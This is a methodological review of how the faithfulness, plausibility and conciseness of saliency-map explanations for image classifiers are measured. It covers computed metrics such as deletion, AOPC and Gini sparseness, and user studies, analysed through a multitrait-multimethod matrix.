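Adding questions to a questionnaire is an easy way to fill cells in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, but it may not add much information. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare written reasons with highlighted words as explanations of why a program considered an online review fake. The participants said which was better on six traits. Each of the six scales was internally consistent, with reliabilities between 0.71 and 0.88. But satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99 after correction for measurement error, and all the correlations among satisfaction, understandability, trust, decision support and persuasiveness were between 0.87 and 0.99. Cognitive load, or how much mental effort the explanation took, had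 much lower correlations with the other traits, from 0.21 to 0.35.

Naveed and colleagues compare this overlap to the halo effects that often appear when people rate a product after using it. A halo effect seems likely here, particularly because someone who preferred the written reasons could have chosen them on every item. The data cannot confirm this, however, because a halo effect and five traits that are actually related look the same when measured with one method. Only a second method could distinguish them.

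### A crossed design

A crossed design measures every trait in several ways. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) does this for readability, which it measures both automatically and with people. The explanations in question describe a model through recognisable patterns instead of pixels. For saliency maps, a design with three traits and three methods could look like this:

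| Trait | Computed score | User task | User rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How far the class score falls when a program covers the marked regions | How many people predict the classifier's output from the image and the map | How well people think the map shows what the classifier used |
| Plausibility | How much of the map lies inside an outline of the object | How many people recognise the object from the marked regions alone | How well the map matches what people would look at themselves |
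| Conciseness | How few regions hold most of the map's total score | How many people can name the marked regions after a brief look | How uncluttered people find the map |

Of the 36 correlations, nine compare two methods for the same trait, nine compare two traits under the same method, and 18 compare measures that share neither. The design includes conciseness as a contrast because nothing in the definition of faithfulness relates it to conciseness. It includes plausibility because that is the trait user measures of faithfulness are most likely to measure by mistake.

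Some cells have manageable problems. The computed plausibility score relies on an outline that a person drew, so it is less independent of the user measures than it looks. In the recognition task, a map that marks half the photograph has an unfair advantage over one that marks a tenth, so the researcher would have to reveal the same area for every map. The problems in the faithfulness row are more serious.

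Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People asked to rate faithfulness will rate plausibility instead. If they are right, the last cell of the faithfulness row contains a second measure of plausibility. The matrix would show this, since the faithfulness rating would correlate more strongly with the plausibility rating than with the computed faithfulness score. But a halo effect would also raise that correlation, so the researcher could not tell how much of it came from people's inability to judge faithfulness.

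They also reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness, using an invented example. A system explains a model's output by marking words in the text. It marks random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model when it is right, doubt it when it is wrong, and make better decisions. Yet the marked words have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Explanations will help users in this way whenever their plausibility correlates with the model's correctness.

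Jacovi and Goldberg mention one user task that comes closer to measuring faithfulness. In forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, people see the input and the explanation and predict the model's output. A faithful explanation should help because it carries information about the model, not only about the right answer. This task is the best candidate for the middle cell, but the punctuation trick still works. With two classes, a person who knows the right answer and has learned that punctuation means an error can predict the output perfectly. People can also predict many outputs from the photograph alone, because a good classifier is usually right. A researcher would therefore need a comparison group without maps and many images that the classifier gets wrong. Even then, the score would depend on how easily people can read the map as well as on how faithful it is.

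If the rating of faithfulness proves unusable, the researcher can drop it and keep eight measures with 28 correlations. But faithfulness, the trait that most of the dispute is about, would then have only one correlation between methods, while conciseness and plausibility would each have three. Splitting the computed scores into two methods would help a little. For example, one method could cover parts of the image, and the other could change the model's weights and check that the map changes too. This would test whether computed measures of faithfulness agree with one another, but not whether they agree with the results of user studies.

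The other traits from the study by Kares and colleagues are harder to measure with both methods. Satisfaction is a feeling, so a metric could only predict what people would say. People could judge robustness, but they would have to compare several maps of nearly identical images for every score. Usefulness looks more promising. Nauta and colleagues list simulated user studies, in which a program performs the user's task, and people can rate in a questionnaire how well they think they understand the model. However, the natural task for usefulness is to predict what the classifier will do, which the design above already uses for faithfulness. A matrix with both traits would need two clearly different tasks to avoid counting the same answers twice.

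### Correlating over algorithms, maps or classes

Computing a correlation also requires a set of objects scored on both measures. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), which compares automatic and human scores for generated text, gives formulas for two common choices of objects. For saliency maps, the formulas use two tables, *X* for the metric and *Y* for the user measure, each with one row for each of *n* images and one column for each of *m* algorithms. *C* is any correlation coefficient.

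- The system-level correlation is *C*(X̄, Ȳ), where X̄ and Ȳ hold each algorithm's average over all images. It shows whether the two measures rank the algorithms in the same way overall.
- The sample-level correlation is (1/*n*) Σ *C*(Xᵢ, Yᵢ), where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the rows for image *i*. It shows whether the measures agree about the algorithms on a typical image.

A researcher can also correlate down the columns, which compares maps of different images by the same algorithm. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) do this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* to check whether different faithfulness metrics measure the same thing. They point out that existing metrics mainly assess the faithfulness of an algorithm, although people who base a decision on one output need to know how faithful the map for that output is.

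These choices can give opposite answers. In the following invented example, each cell contains a faithfulness score followed by the percentage of users who predicted the classifier's output:

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Algorithm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 20, 70 | 30, 80 | 40, 90 |
| Image 2 | 30, 60 | 40, 70 | 50, 80 |
| Image 3 | 40, 50 | 50, 60 | 60, 70 |
| Average | 30, 60 | 40, 70 | 50, 80 |

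Across the algorithms' averages, the correlation is 1, because the algorithm with the higher faithfulness score always helps users more. Within each algorithm, it is −1, because users do worse on images with higher faithfulness scores. If the researcher correlates all nine pairs without separating them by algorithm or image, the correlation is exactly 0.

This pattern could easily arise in practice. When an image is full of clear evidence for the right class, users will find the output easy to predict. But covering the marked region may barely lower the classifier's score, because the rest of the image still contains enough evidence. Dembinsky and colleagues mention this weakness of metrics that remove parts of the input. The two measures would then move in opposite directions from image to image, even though a better algorithm would improve both. Kares and colleagues' results contain a reversal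 of this kind for one measure of conciseness.

The object should therefore match the decision that the scores will inform. A strong correlation across algorithms doesn't justify using a metric to pick out one algorithm's trustworthy maps, while a metric with a weak correlation across maps may still be suitable for choosing an algorithm.

Studies rarely compare many algorithms, and with only three, two unrelated measures will rank them identically one time in six. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 metrics over nine algorithms and three dummy maps: random noise, an edge filter and a blob in the centre. It averaged each score over 2,000 images, which makes the averages stable but still leaves only twelve objects. With twelve objects, an ordinary correlation must reach about 0.58 to differ significantly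 from zero. The dummy maps can also raise a correlation if both measures merely score noise below real maps. Adding user measures for twelve algorithms would cost about £4,200 in payments alone, at the rate that Kares and colleagues paid for three.

There are many single maps to use as objects, but some measures do not provide a score for each map. One faithfulness metric that Tomsett and colleagues discuss removes the most relevant pixels from all the training images, trains a new classifier and records how much accuracy falls, which gives one result for the whole saliency algorithm. In the study by Kares and colleagues, participants filled in the satisfaction questionnaire once, after seeing maps for all twelve classes, so their answers do not show which class had the most satisfying maps. The study does have estimates of accuracy for each class. To relate these estimates to the metrics,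 Kares and colleagues used classes as the objects and averaged each metric over the three maps that participants saw.

User measures also vary between people, since some participants are more generous or more skilled than others. Kares and colleagues allowed for this by giving each participant a separate baseline in their statistical model. *PREVis* (2024), which validates a questionnaire about how readable people find charts and diagrams, compares its ratings with computed measures of graph layout. The correlations were much higher after removing the differences between participants. A low correlation between a metric and a rating may therefore come from how people use the rating scale, and a researcher should check this before concluding that either measure is flawed.

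### One quality or a sum of merits

Papers often treat "explanation quality" as one thing that every good measure should detect. Whether low correlations between measures are a bad sign depends on whether this is true. Psychologists distinguish two models, which *Position* (2025), a paper on testing AI systems, states mathematically.

In a reflective model, an unobserved property causes all the scores. Each score *x* equals λξ + ε, where ξ is the property, λ is how strongly the score depends on it, and ε is error. If the property and all the scores have the same spread and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two scores is the product of their λ values. Two measures that depend on quality with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore have a correlation of 0.56. A correlation near zero would mean that at least one of them hardly measures quality.

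In a formative model, the scores make up the property. Quality η is a weighted sum, such as γ₁ × faithfulness + γ₂ × conciseness + γ₃ × satisfaction, and the parts need not correlate. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) gives software quality as an example. A program that finds bugs can be accurate, efficient and easy to use, but these merits may be only weakly related, so convergent and discriminant validity are less helpful for judging whether the merits add up to a good measure of quality.

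The quality of a saliency map seems better described as a sum of separate properties. Dembinsky and colleagues tried to define their seven properties to be as independent as possible. Nauta and colleagues note that an explanation has to balance completeness against compactness, because covering more of the model's behaviour usually takes more space, so these two properties could even correlate negatively. If explanation quality is a sum, we should expect a low correlation between a faithfulness metric and a satisfaction questionnaire, and it is not evidence against either measure.

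Adding up scores for different traits requires weights, and researchers have not agreed on any. Even a simple tally of metrics gives more weight to traits that more metrics measure. Guided backpropagation came first in such a tally in the study by Kares and colleagues, but three of the seven metrics measured faithfulness, two conciseness, one robustness and one localisation. Someone who cares mainly about robustness would have chosen LIME from the same results.

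The argument only justifies disagreement between measures of overall quality. Two measures meant to measure the same property, such as faithfulness, should still correlate. The rows of the matrix should therefore be specific traits rather than overall quality.

However, faithfulness may have more than one part. Nauta and colleagues separate correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). If a classifier used three regions of an image, a map that marks only one of them is correct but incomplete, and a map that marks all three along with background it didn't use is complete but partly incorrect. Dembinsky and colleagues treat correctness and completeness as one property because the two are hard to separate in practice. If two faithfulness metrics disagree, one may be wrong, or they may be sensitive to different parts of faithfulness.

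A researcher could explain away any low correlation by deciding afterwards that the trait was a sum. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) recommends specifying the model in advance and asking, among other things, whether the measures are interchangeable. If a researcher could drop one faithfulness metric without changing what "faithfulness" means, the remaining metrics should agree with it. If dropping it would leave out something essential, such as completeness, that aspect needs its own row.

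## How the mathematical metrics are computed, and whether they agree with one another

Researchers who have compared faithfulness metrics have often found that the ranking of saliency maps depends on the metric, and sometimes on the colour used to cover pixels. If two metrics were interchangeable, they would rank the maps in much the same order.

### Covering the image step by step

Most faithfulness metrics measure how a classifier's output changes when parts of an image are covered. To compute the deletion metric, a program covers the pixels or patches one at a time, from the highest saliency score to the lowest, and runs the classifier again after each one. It then plots the class probability against the share of the image covered and calculates the area under the curve. A small area is a good score because covering the parts that matter most to the classifier should make the probability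 fall early.

Suppose a program cuts a photograph of a dog into four patches: the face, the body and two patches of background. Map A ranks the face first, then the body, then the background. Map B ranks the two background patches first, then the face, then the body. In this invented example, the probability of the dog's class changes as follows:

| Patches covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
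| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area is 0.25 times the sum of the averages of neighbouring values. For map A this is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.075), or about 0.29. For map B it is 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.65 + 0.35 + 0.125), or about 0.49. Map A is better on this metric because its area is smaller.

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, averages the falls in probability instead:

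AOPC = 1/(*L* + 1) × Σₖ [*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*ₖ)]

Here *f*(*x*ₖ) is the class probability after *k* steps, *L* is the number of steps, and the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *L*. Researchers then average the result over all images. Map A scores 0.57 and map B 0.41, and higher is better. AOPC is the starting probability minus the average height of the deletion curve. If a program covers the whole image in the same steps and with the same colour for both metrics, they must rank any set of maps of that image identically.

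A program can also cover the least relevant patches first. The probability should then stay high for as long as possible, so a lower AOPC is better. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the most relevant pixels first, and a larger area under the curve is better. With the same fill, insertion produces the same images as covering the least relevant patches first, but in reverse order. Deletion is therefore nearly the same metric as AOPC with the most relevant patches covered first, and insertion is nearly the same as AOPC with the least relevant covered first.

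### Metrics that use the size of the scores

Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the patches. Faithfulness correlation also depends on how large their scores are. The program draws many random subsets *S* of the patches and, for each subset, adds up the saliency scores *a*ᵢ and records how far the probability falls when it covers the whole subset. The metric is the correlation *r* between the two lists:

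*r*( Σ *a*ᵢ for *i* in *S*, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* covered) )

In the simplest version, each subset is a single patch. Suppose covering the face, the body and the two background patches separately lowers the probability by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and map A gives them scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The correlation between the drops and the scores is almost exactly 1. A sharper version of the map, with scores of 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, ranks the patches in the same order, so its deletion score is still 0.29, but its faithfulness correlation falls to 0.84. Two faithfulness metrics can therefore disagree about a map even when both work as intended.

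The sharper map does better on conciseness. Entropy measures how evenly a map spreads its scores. The program divides each score (ignoring its sign) by the total to get a share *p*ᵢ, then calculates −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) also divides the result by the logarithm of the number of patches, so that 0 means one patch has the whole score and 1 means all patches have equal shares. On this scale, map A scores 0.82 and its sharper version 0.21.

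Gini sparseness borrows an index that economists use for inequality of income. The program sorts the *n* scores from smallest to largest and calculates

*G* = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *a*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *a*ᵢ)

An even map has a Gini index of 0, and the index approaches 1 as the scores concentrate on a few of many pixels. Map A has an index of 0.38 and the sharper version 0.70. Neither entropy nor the Gini index uses the classifier or the position of the patches, so shuffling a map's pixels at random would leave both values unchanged.

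Average sensitivity measures robustness. If Φ(*x*) is the map for image *x*, the metric is the average of ‖Φ(*y*) − Φ(*x*)‖ over random copies *y* that differ from *x* by at most a small amount. Maximum sensitivity is the largest of these differences. Low values are better for both, so a map that never changes, such as a fixed blob in the centre, gets a perfect score. These metrics are slow to compute because the algorithm has to produce a new map for every copy. For one slow algorithm and only ten copies per image, Stassin and colleagues needed about 22 hours with five jobs running in parallel.

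The energy pointing game divides the total saliency inside a hand-drawn box around the object by the total saliency of the map. The plain pointing game score depends only on whether the most salient pixel lies inside the box. A uniform map scores 0.6 on the energy version if the box fills 60 percent of the photograph, so object size affects the result. Both are localisation scores, so they measure plausibility.

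### Why the fill matters

A program that covers a patch has to fill it with something. Suppose the table above used a grey fill, and the dog in the example is dark and stands in snow. With a black fill, covering the dog barely changes the picture, while covering the snow changes it a lot. Map A's probabilities might then be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05, and map B's 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. The areas are 0.57 and 0.42, so map B now scores better, although only the fill has changed.

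Tomsett and colleagues saw such a change in practice. When they covered pixels, most relevant first, with the dataset's average colour, an algorithm called gradient × input had the best AOPC. SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution with a method from game theory, had the best AOPC when they used random colours.

Stassin and colleagues calculated six faithfulness metrics with black, white and two kinds of random fill, and checked whether the fill changed how each metric ranked the algorithms. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of algorithms that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For deletion, τ between two fills sometimes fell below 0.2. τ stayed above 0.85 for every pair of fills with only one metric, which covers square patches instead of single pixels.

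Every fill makes the image less like the training data, which can itself lower the probability. A fill can also leave information behind. Tomsett and colleagues point out that giving every pixel along an edge the average colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves the edge in place. Even the shape of the covered area can reveal the class, for example when it has the outline of a dog.

Researchers have tried to find less disruptive fills. Remove and Debias (ROAD) replaces each covered pixel with a noisy mixture of its neighbours, so that the hole is harder to see. Blurring the covered area also looks more natural than a plain fill, but it removes less information. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) found in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, still gave fully blurred photographs an average score of around 0.3 for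 the right class, compared with almost 0 for plain or random fills.

Saifullah and colleagues choose the fill by experiment. They replace between 10 and 80 percent of the input at random and keep the fill that harms the classifier's performance least, reasoning that any further harm probably comes from the image looking strange. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because a fill can also do little harm by leaving much of the evidence in place, as blurring does.

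### Consistency from one image to the next

In psychology, a test that gives inconsistent results cannot be valid, and Tomsett and colleagues were among the first to apply this argument to saliency metrics. Earlier studies had reported each algorithm's average score but not how much the scores varied between images. Tomsett and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and scored maps from four saliency algorithms on all 10,000 test images. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, whose output looks like a saliency map but does not depend on the classifier.

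They treated each image as a rater who ranks the algorithms, and measured how well the raters agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often regard anything under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for AOPC with the most relevant pixels first. This was partly due to the edge detector, which consistently ranked low on that metric. Without the edge detector, the highest value was 0.37, and the single-pixel version of faithfulness correlation reached only 0.04 with the same fill.

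The average scores are still useful when alpha is low. With 10,000 images, they were precise enough to show which algorithm does best overall on this metric and network. But the ranking is little help in predicting which algorithm will give the most faithful map of a new photograph. The disagreement between images is also not all random error, because one algorithm may really be better for some photographs and worse for others.

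More seriously, the averages ranked the algorithms in the opposite order when the program covered the least relevant pixels first instead of the most relevant. Gradient × input came last, and the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. Edge-like maps assign low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs. Gradient × input and SHAP also give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, and the program covers those first. This should raise the probability of the class, but it was already above 0.99 for 59 percent of the images and could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where the classifier was less sure, these algorithms did better than covering pixels in random order, as expected.

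These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, obtained higher values with a metric that doesn't cover any part of the image. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the class to be explained and two from other classes. Their precision score is the share of a map's positive saliency that falls on the two photographs of the class to be explained. The energy pointing game uses the same formula, but with the box instead of these two photographs.

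For precision with ResNet-50 and eight algorithms, alpha was 0.71 on mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It rose to 0.88 when the mosaics combined tabby cats with sports cars, and fell to 0.25 when they combined two very similar mountain dog breeds. With VGG11, a smaller network, the corresponding values were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14. A metric's reliability depends heavily on the classifier and the images, so a figure from one study cannot simply be copied into another study's matrix. The drop for the mountain dogs is reasonable because evidence for one breed also appears in photographs of the other, which leaves little for the score to detect.

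Sensitivity, another of the scores, shows that a high alpha can mean little. In this study, it is the share of saliency on the correct photographs that is positive, counting both positive and negative values in the total. Fresz and colleagues expected near-random scores for the mountain dogs, yet the four algorithms that can give negative values ranked in almost the same order on every mosaic, with an alpha of 0.98. One of the four, B-cos, hardly ever gives negative values, so it will score close to 1 whatever the picture shows. The consistent ranking probably reflects this tendency more than the quality of the maps, a case of what Campbell and Fiske call method variance.

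### Agreement between metrics

Conciseness metrics mostly agree with one another, as do robustness metrics. Stassin and colleagues compared 14 metrics using two networks on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. Entropy and Gini sparseness produced almost the same ranking (τ between 0.94 and 1.00), and average and maximum sensitivity agreed nearly as closely (0.88 to 1.00). The metrics in each pair are hardly independent, since they summarise the same numbers in two ways.

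Faithfulness metrics agreed much less. No pair correlated significantly in all three experiments, although faithfulness correlation and its single-pixel version correlated at 0.82 and 0.73 on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, the dummy map of random noise ranked well on deletion.

Tomsett and colleagues had already found weak and inconsistent relations across images. They correlated pairs of metrics separately for each algorithm:

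| Pair of metrics | Correlation across images |
|---|---|
| Single-pixel faithfulness and AOPC, most relevant first | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Single-pixel faithfulness and AOPC, least relevant first | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 to 0.77 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, with random and average colours | 0.57 to 0.77 |

For AOPC with the least relevant pixels first, a low value is good, and the paper does not mention reversing the scale. If the correlations use the raw values, the 0.77 in the third row means that images with good scores in one order tend to have bad scores in the other, and the negative values in the second row indicate slight agreement.

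Vandersmissen and Oramas did reverse the scores where necessary, so a positive correlation always means agreement. They applied eight algorithms to ImageNet photographs and, like Tomsett and colleagues, correlated the metrics across photographs for one algorithm at a time. Their averages for ResNet-50 also make it possible to calculate rank correlations across the eight algorithms, which the last column shows:

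| Pair of metrics | Across photographs, one algorithm at a time | Across the eight algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | −0.72 to −0.64 | −0.62 |
| Deletion and ROAD | 0.70 to 0.93 | −0.33 |
| Insertion and ROAD | −0.90 to −0.67 | 0.90 |

In two of the three rows, the sign of the correlation depends on whether the metrics are used to compare algorithms or photographs. With only eight algorithms, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 in magnitude to be significant, so the −0.62 and −0.33 may be chance. The 0.90 between Insertion and ROAD exceeds that threshold and is less likely to be chance. These two metrics rank the algorithms very similarly, but their rankings of the photographs by map quality strongly disagree.

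Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that insertion and deletion reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation. Insertion rewards pixels that are sufficient for the prediction, and deletion rewards pixels that are necessary for it. This may partly explain why the two metrics disagree, but a simpler reason is that the photographs differ. For some, the class probability falls as soon as anything is covered, while for others it holds until little of the image is left. With almost any map, the first kind will get good deletion and ROAD scores and poor insertion scores, and the second kind the reverse. Much of what these metrics measure across photographs may therefore be how fragile the prediction is.

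The results from CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. For AOPC with the most relevant pixels first, photographs that scored well with one algorithm's maps also tended to score well with another's, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67. Maps of frogs generally scored better than maps of other classes in this order, and worse when the least relevant pixels came first. On the mosaics of cats and cars, where nothing was covered, most correlations between algorithms were close to zero and the highest was 0.54.

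Fragility would also explain why studies disagree about how much the fill matters. Vandersmissen and Oramas found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between deletion with an average colour and deletion with random colours, while the rankings by Stassin and colleagues changed a great deal with the fill. The correlations were calculated across photographs, which stay fragile or robust whatever the colour. Stassin and colleagues ranked algorithms, and averaging over 2,000 photographs removes most of the effect of fragility and leaves the smaller differences between the maps.

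The metrics also disagree when comparing algorithms because the algorithms' maps differ in texture. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad mark scattered single pixels, while Grad-CAM marks a smooth area. Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the scattered maps and scored them again. SmoothGrad's insertion score improved from 0.39 to 0.57, and its ROAD score improved from 0.45 to 0.19, where lower is better. Its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.101 to 0.109. Blurring added no information about the classifier, so much of the difference between the algorithms on insertion and ROAD came from how coarse their maps are.

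A larger study, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), found more agreement between insertion and deletion. It ranked 17 algorithms with 20 metrics, combining the scores from three image datasets and three networks. LIME came last on both insertion and deletion, KernelSHAP came second to last, and DeepLIFT SHAP was near the top. The two metrics evidently don't always oppose each other, and whether they do may depend on which algorithms a study includes and which fill each metric uses.

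Klein and colleagues also tested how often the metrics for a trait agreed about an algorithm more closely than random rankings would. The metrics passed this test in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients, but only about 27 percent of the time for four others, including occlusion, which makes its map by covering parts of the image in turn. The network and dataset made little difference. KernelSHAP ranked low on most faithfulness metrics and DeepLIFT SHAP ranked high, so the metrics seem to agree mainly about algorithms near the top or bottom of the rankings.

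The three metrics of conciseness agreed almost completely, but Klein and colleagues were suspicious of this agreement. The metrics rated Grad-CAM's maps as more complex than most others, although a person would call a single smooth blob simple. This happens because the metrics treat every pixel separately, so a blob of 5,000 neighbouring pixels counts as 5,000 marked pixels. The metrics agree because none of them accounts for position, and user ratings of how uncluttered a map looks would probably contradict all three.

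Faithfulness metrics agreed most strongly in a study of scanned documents. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 algorithms on forms, receipts and similar pages, using four models and 17 metrics. Rankings by AOPC, faithfulness correlation, its single-patch version and two further metrics correlated strongly with one another. A sixth metric, which compares the sum of the saliency scores with the fall in probability, correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Conciseness metrics agreed less than they do on photographs, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.66 between entropy, Gini sparseness and a count of non-negligible scores.

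Two faithfulness metrics in the study correlated with none of the others, and neither distinguished between the algorithms. One of them, monotonicity, gives a map a score of 1 if the probability rises at every step as the program adds patches, and 0 otherwise. Almost every map scored 0. Stassin and colleagues had the same problem and used the percentage of rising steps instead. A score that barely varies can't correlate much with anything, so monotonicity's low correlations aren't evidence about the other metrics.

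Newer metrics do not always fit into a single row of the matrix. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called MSI that combines sufficiency (whether the marked region alone is enough for the prediction) with minimality (how small that region is). A single score is convenient for choosing between maps, but a correlation between MSI and a user task could come from either faithfulness or conciseness.

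### How shared procedures inflate agreement

The metrics may agree more on documents because Saifullah and colleagues added up each algorithm's scores within the same words and image patches before applying most of the metrics. This removes the difference between scattered and smooth maps, which caused trouble with photographs. If that difference is unrelated to a map's quality, the higher correlations are closer to the truth.

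Nearly all the faithfulness metrics also used the same patches and the same fill, which could raise the correlations without making any metric more valid. Suppose a grey square over a patch of grass resembles something the classifier associates with another class. The probability of the original class falls sharply, although the grass did not matter. Deletion, AOPC and faithfulness correlation will then all give higher scores to maps that mark the grass, and this shared error will count as agreement. One of the two further metrics in the strongly correlated group overlaps with AOPC more directly, because it measures the area between the AOPC curves for the two removal orders.

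Saliency algorithms can also use the same procedure as the metrics. Occlusion was the most faithful algorithm overall on the documents, where the metrics used the same fill as the algorithm. In Klein and colleagues' rankings for images, occlusion came third on a metric that covers regions and sixteenth on one that covers single pixels. Occlusion may be good at finding important regions, but it also has an advantage on metrics that resemble its own method.

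A researcher could measure this inflation by calculating each metric with several fills. If deletion with grey agrees with faithfulness correlation with grey, but not with faithfulness correlation with random colours, the shared fill causes much of the agreement. Otherwise it is safer to treat all metrics that cover parts of the image as one measurement method.

### Which cells these results fill

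All of these correlations belong to the block of the matrix for computed scores:

| Comparison | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion with average and random colours | Reliability of a faithfulness metric | 0.94 to 0.98 across photographs (Vandersmissen and Oramas) |
| Entropy and Gini sparseness | Reliability of conciseness | τ of 0.94 to 1.00 across algorithms (Stassin and colleagues) |
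| Average and maximum sensitivity | Reliability of robustness | τ of 0.88 to 1.00 across algorithms (Stassin and colleagues) |
| Insertion and deletion | Convergence of two faithfulness metrics | −0.72 to −0.64 across photographs (Vandersmissen and Oramas) |
| Covering parts of the image and randomising the model's weights | Convergence of two computed methods for faithfulness | No significant correlation across algorithms on ImageNet (Stassin and colleagues) |
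| Deletion and the pointing game | Separation of faithfulness from plausibility | −0.05 to 0.09 across photographs (Vandersmissen and Oramas) |

Insertion and deletion should both measure faithfulness, but across photographs their scores have a strong negative correlation. The computed scores therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's criteria even without user data, although the near-zero correlations in the last row look like good discriminant validity. Fragile predictions may cause the negative correlation. A researcher could test this by comparing several maps of the same photograph, since these share the same prediction.

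The fifth row comes closest to testing convergent validity without users, because randomising the weights doesn't involve covering any part of the image. However, Stassin and colleagues treat randomisation as a test of a separate property, and their result is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems. With twelve sets of maps and a correction for 91 pairs of metrics, τ has to reach roughly 0.7 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

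None of these studies asked people to do anything with the maps, so the cells that link computed scores to user measures remain empty. When researchers fill them, a metric's low reliability will limit how strongly it can correlate with a user task, and the choice of metric can decide whether the correlation is positive or negative. If users did best with the algorithms that score well on insertion, a study that used insertion on the eight algorithms above would find that metrics and users agree, while one that used deletion could find the opposite from the same maps and participants.

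## What user studies of saliency maps measure, and how reliably

The outcome of a user study depends heavily on the task, much as a metric's ranking can depend on the fill. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of how well people performed with saliency maps. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without maps, 55 percent found a benefit, 30 percent found harm and 70 percent found no effect. These figures overlap because many studies found different effects in different conditions. The choice of saliency algorithm mattered less than Müller expected. Maps helped most often with tasks about the classifier, such as noticing that it relies on the background, and rarely when people had to classify the photograph themselves.

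### Predicting the classifier's output

In forward simulation, participants predict a classifier's outputs, and their score is the share they predict correctly. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran an early forward simulation study with 64 people who had a technical background. For each of 14 photographs, participants predicted whether a version of VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse. Before each prediction, they saw twelve similar images with the classifier's results. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map next to each of these images, but nobody saw a map for the photograph itself.

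Participants who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7 percent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 percent for those who did not (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer out of 14 photographs.

Both percentages depend on which photographs the researchers chose. The classifier had correctly detected the animal in six of them, missed it in four, and falsely detected it in the other four. A participant who reported whether the animal was present would have been right six times out of 14, or 43 percent. One who always answered "detected" would have scored 71 percent, well above the average with maps. The difference between the two groups is therefore more informative than either percentage.

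The participants relied on what they knew about the objects. They expected the classifier to be right in 67 percent of cases, but it was right in only 43 percent. The maps changed what people noticed more than what they could predict. When Alqaraawi and colleagues asked which features the classifier was sensitive to, 84 percent of the answers given with maps named features that a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55 percent of those given without. But a map can't highlight a general property such as contrast or lighting, and a participant who has noticed the ears still has to work out how much they matter in the next photograph.

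Baer and colleagues designed a task in which prior knowledge of the objects was no help. Participants had to learn from feedback how a simulated AI sorted time-series plots into "Class A" and "Class B". Their scores therefore also depend on how quickly they learn.

Forward simulation can test different things even with identical instructions. Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues in which participants always predicted the classifier's output. Maps helped them detect a bias and learn how the classifier told similar leaves apart, but did not help with images that the classifier often confused. Müller attributes this to the fact that a map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence. If two species of fox differ only slightly in the face, a perfectly faithful map will mark the face for both, and people will do badly however good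 the saliency algorithm is.

### Recognising what a map shows

Some studies have participants identify what a map depicts, without predicting anything about the classifier. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 people a heatmap next to a masked copy of the photograph and asked them, "What is this object?" The study ensured that no algorithm gained an advantage by revealing more of the image. The task is well controlled, but it measures plausibility, so a faithful map of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would score poorly.

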